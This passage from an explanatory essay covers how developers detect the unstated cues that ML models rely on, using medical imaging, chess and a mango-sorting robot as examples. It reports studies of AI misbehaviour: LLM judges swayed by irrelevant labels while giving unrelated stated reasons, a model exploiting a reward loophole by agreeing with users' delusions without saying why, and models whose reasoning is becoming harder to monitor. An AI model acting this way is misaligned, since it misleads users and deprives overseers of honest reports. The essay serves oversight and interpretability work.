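She may also recognise a cue of her own this way, even if she has never had a word for it. But people can accept a plausible description too readily, so it would be better not to tell her what the model decided. The developers could mix the edited images with ordinary ones, ask her to judge them all without having to explain her answers, and see whether her answers change along with the model's. If the model's answer changes and hers doesn't, the model is responding to something she doesn't use. If both change, they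 may share the cue, or the edit may have changed several things at once.

Highlighting the important part of an image tells an expert less than showing her an edited version. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual* that the relevant information in medical images often consists of texture and structure. A highlighted patch of lung shows a radiologist where to look, but an edited one also shows what would have to be different for the model to classify the image differently.

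The method is limited by the network that makes the edits, which can draw only what it has learned to draw. If dark moles usually appear on a certain kind of skin in its training images, it may change the skin along with the mole. Many classifiers also change their answer after alterations too slight for anyone to see, which leaves an expert nothing to examine. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* addresses this in photographs of the retina by guiding the edits with classifiers built to resist such alterations. The edits added signs of disease to healthy eyes but kept the blood vessels recognisably the same, and experts found the pictures realistic. However, the edits may show what a robust classifier uses rather than what the hospital's ordinary one uses.

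An edited photograph is little help with the mango sorter, because she can't press the fruit in it. The developers could instead alter the robot's pressure readings to find the firmness at which its answer changes, then have her sort real mangoes of that firmness.

### Maps of influential pixels

Developers with access to the network can calculate which pixels most affect its answer and display them as a saliency map. The map is quick to make and easy to look at, but it is a poor way to discover unsuspected shortcuts.

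In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones. Several popular explanation methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps can't have depended on what the networks had learned. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and three colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts, then tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to somebody who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were unreliable, especially when the shortcut was something like a slight blur in the background rather than a visible object. Some maps also indicated a shortcut in networks that didn't use it.

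This is partly because a saliency map, like a gaze record, gives only a location, so it can't show whether the model is using the colour of a mango's peel or its wrinkles. Nor can it single out a blur, which has no particular location. Maps are more useful for checking a suspicion that the model relies on a separate object, such as a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray.

### Asking the model

A language model can explain its decisions, but it may leave out what influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose the better of two answers or stories and give a short reason. The researchers added made-up labels, for example dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950.

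GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to factual questions 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label, and 42% when the labels were swapped. Attributing an answer to an expert instead of an unknown source also made GPT-4o more likely to choose it. Both models' stated reasons cited the answers' clarity or completeness and never mentioned the labels.

The instructions for the factual questions told the models to consider correctness and clarity and to be brief, so a model had some reason not to mention a date. Each test also had only 100 pairs, so a few of the smaller effects could be chance. But the 30-point shift is large, and a developer would not have learned of it from reading the models' reasons. Swapping the labels, which turns every pair into a small conflict test, revealed it.

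Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a model with rewards that contained a loophole. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only for users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI. The trained model's written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others.

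Biddulph and Carroll then left the model unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions, keeping the versions that earned more of the same reward. The resulting instructions often described the loophole in plain language. When the researchers removed those descriptions, the model exploited the loophole less and did better by the standard they cared about.

A developer could use this method on a human teacher's ratings to find out what they reward before training a model on them. The method finds what the reward encourages, which may differ from what a particular trained model has learned. It also works only for cues that somebody can put into an instruction. The researchers chose simple loopholes, and in most of their experiments they told the second model to look for one.

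### Naming what is inside

Researchers can also look for a cue in the network's internal activity. Spangher and colleagues tried this with the model that was better than any list of written criteria at predicting which stories readers would vote for. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and found 194 features that tracked the part of the predictions the criteria didn't explain.

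A language model read the stories that most activated each of the 12 strongest features and gave each feature a name, such as "domestic subversion via intimate voice". Another model then scored all 7,008 stories for each named quality. If the names were right, these scores should have correlated with the features' activations. The correlation was between 0 and 0.11 for 11 of the features and 0.24 for the other. Spangher and colleagues conclude only that the naming failed, since the features might still match something that a better description would capture.

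The names sounded like real insights about fiction, and someone might have believed them without the second step. Descriptions of the texts also needed checking. The researchers turned 89 descriptions of what the criteria had missed into measurements, and only 47 measured what they were meant to. For instance, the judge found that 99% of jokes contained a move that regular readers would consider cheap or overused. That may be accurate, but a trait that nearly all the jokes share can't explain why some did better than others.

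A developer who names a feature "softness" should test whether the name predicts the feature's activity on new mangoes. If it does, she still has to find out whether the robot's decisions depend on the feature, which she can do by changing the feature's activity or building conflict cases.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical safety problems. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

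Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are among the more promising results. Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The new version gives better results partly because it discards noisy data and filters out misleading words afterwards.

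Such tools are becoming more necessary because models are putting less of their thinking into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning will probably catch fewer shortcuts in future models.

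Unreported cues are especially hard to identify with internal tools, which translate the model's activity into words that people already use. If the sorter's cue has no name, the closest word may be wrong. For now, these tools are best used to find possible cues for developers to test in other ways.

### When an unfamiliar cue is a good one

If the tests show that a model relies on a cue its teacher has never used, the teacher may want to remove it. But there are three separate questions to consider: whether experts use the cue, whether it will keep working in new conditions, and whether anyone should use it for this purpose.

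In 2018, researchers at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina and found that it could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. But the patients' records supplied the right answers, so the doctors' inability to see the cue was no reason to doubt the network's predictions.

In a 2023 follow-up, Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied maps of what a similar network responded to, listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and measured them in other images. Nine seemed real, and five of those, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men, held up in another set of images. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose from chance level to clearly better than chance. Maps of influential pixels were useful here because the researchers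 used them to form guesses and then checked every guess on new data.

So a cue that experts don't use can be real, and people can sometimes learn it. Whether a model should use it depends on the task. A model that estimates heart disease risk from photographs of the retina could reasonably take the person's sex into account, because sex is a recognised risk factor. It would not be reasonable for a model to do this when screening job applicants from the same photographs.

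Other cues are harder to identify. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this, and the networks did better than chance even on images that the researchers had degraded until they hardly looked like X-rays. Nobody has fully explained how the networks do it. In 2024, William Lotter found that technical settings, such as how an X-ray is cropped and displayed, influenced the predictions. Part of the cue may therefore lie in how hospitals take and process the images, and that part could disappear when a hospital changes its equipment.

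Using race as a stand-in for disease would be objectionable even if it were a stable cue. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group of patients, their records make that group look healthier than it is. A model that recognises the group can then repeat the error while agreeing closely with the records. More data from the same doctors would strengthen the pattern.

But even if a network can predict race from an X-ray, a network for detecting pneumonia doesn't necessarily use race. To find out, developers have to examine the pneumonia network's own answers. They can compare how often it misses the disease in each racial group, using diagnoses that don't depend on the original doctors, or edit the images and see whether its answers change.

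DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human teacher whose cues it could have missed. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that went with its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time.

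The study tested only four players, had no comparison group, and defined the "best" move as AlphaZero's own choice. But AlphaZero plays better than any human, which is a good independent reason to trust its choices. The rules of chess also don't change over time, and playing an unusual plan wrongs nobody. The grandmasters learned the ideas from examples without the researchers having to name them first, much as people learn a skill from a teacher who can't explain it.

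When the mango robot uses a cue that surprises the sorter, the developers have reason to investigate it. Suppose the robot relies on a certain near-infrared colour to judge ripeness. The developers can check whether that colour also goes with ripeness in fruit from other orchards and varieties. If it does, the packing house may want to keep the cue, but it should know that the robot no longer judges fruit the way the sorter does.

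### An order for the tests

An overseer who suspects nothing in particular can begin with the cheapest tests and use the expensive ones to find new suspects. Each step misses some shortcuts:

| Step | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect some right answers that don't come from the teacher | Shortcuts that also go with the truth, such as a chest drain in patients with a collapsed lung |
| 2. Train simple models on parts of the input to find possible shortcuts | Shortcuts that need several parts together; whether the model uses the ones that turn up |
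| 3. Build about 20 conflict cases for each suspect, in both directions | Every cue that nobody has suspected |
| 4. Run the model twice and compare its repeated mistakes with those of several experts | A shortcut that fails on the same cases as the experts' cue, or that has caused few mistakes so far |
| 5. Have an expert judge edited inputs without knowing what the model decided | Changes that the editing network can't make or the expert can't perceive |
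| 6. Look through explanations and internal activity for new suspects, and take them back to step 3 | Cues that the model doesn't mention and that the tools misname |
| 7. Test the model on new suppliers, equipment and places | Shortcuts that happen to work there too |

When a step reveals a cue that the teacher doesn't use, the overseer has to decide whether it is acceptable for the task, which no test can settle alone. The overseer may have to consult the people the decisions affect, as with a model that uses a patient's race as a cue when reading an X-ray.

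Some checking has to continue once the robot is at work, because new fruit can bring new conflicts between cues. If the robot's shortcut makes it misjudge one mango in 500 after the season changes, a sorter who presses 50 randomly chosen mangoes a day will take ten days on average to find the first mistake. She could find it much sooner by choosing fruit whose colour and pressure readings disagree. That works only if colour is the shortcut, so some of her daily sample should stay random.
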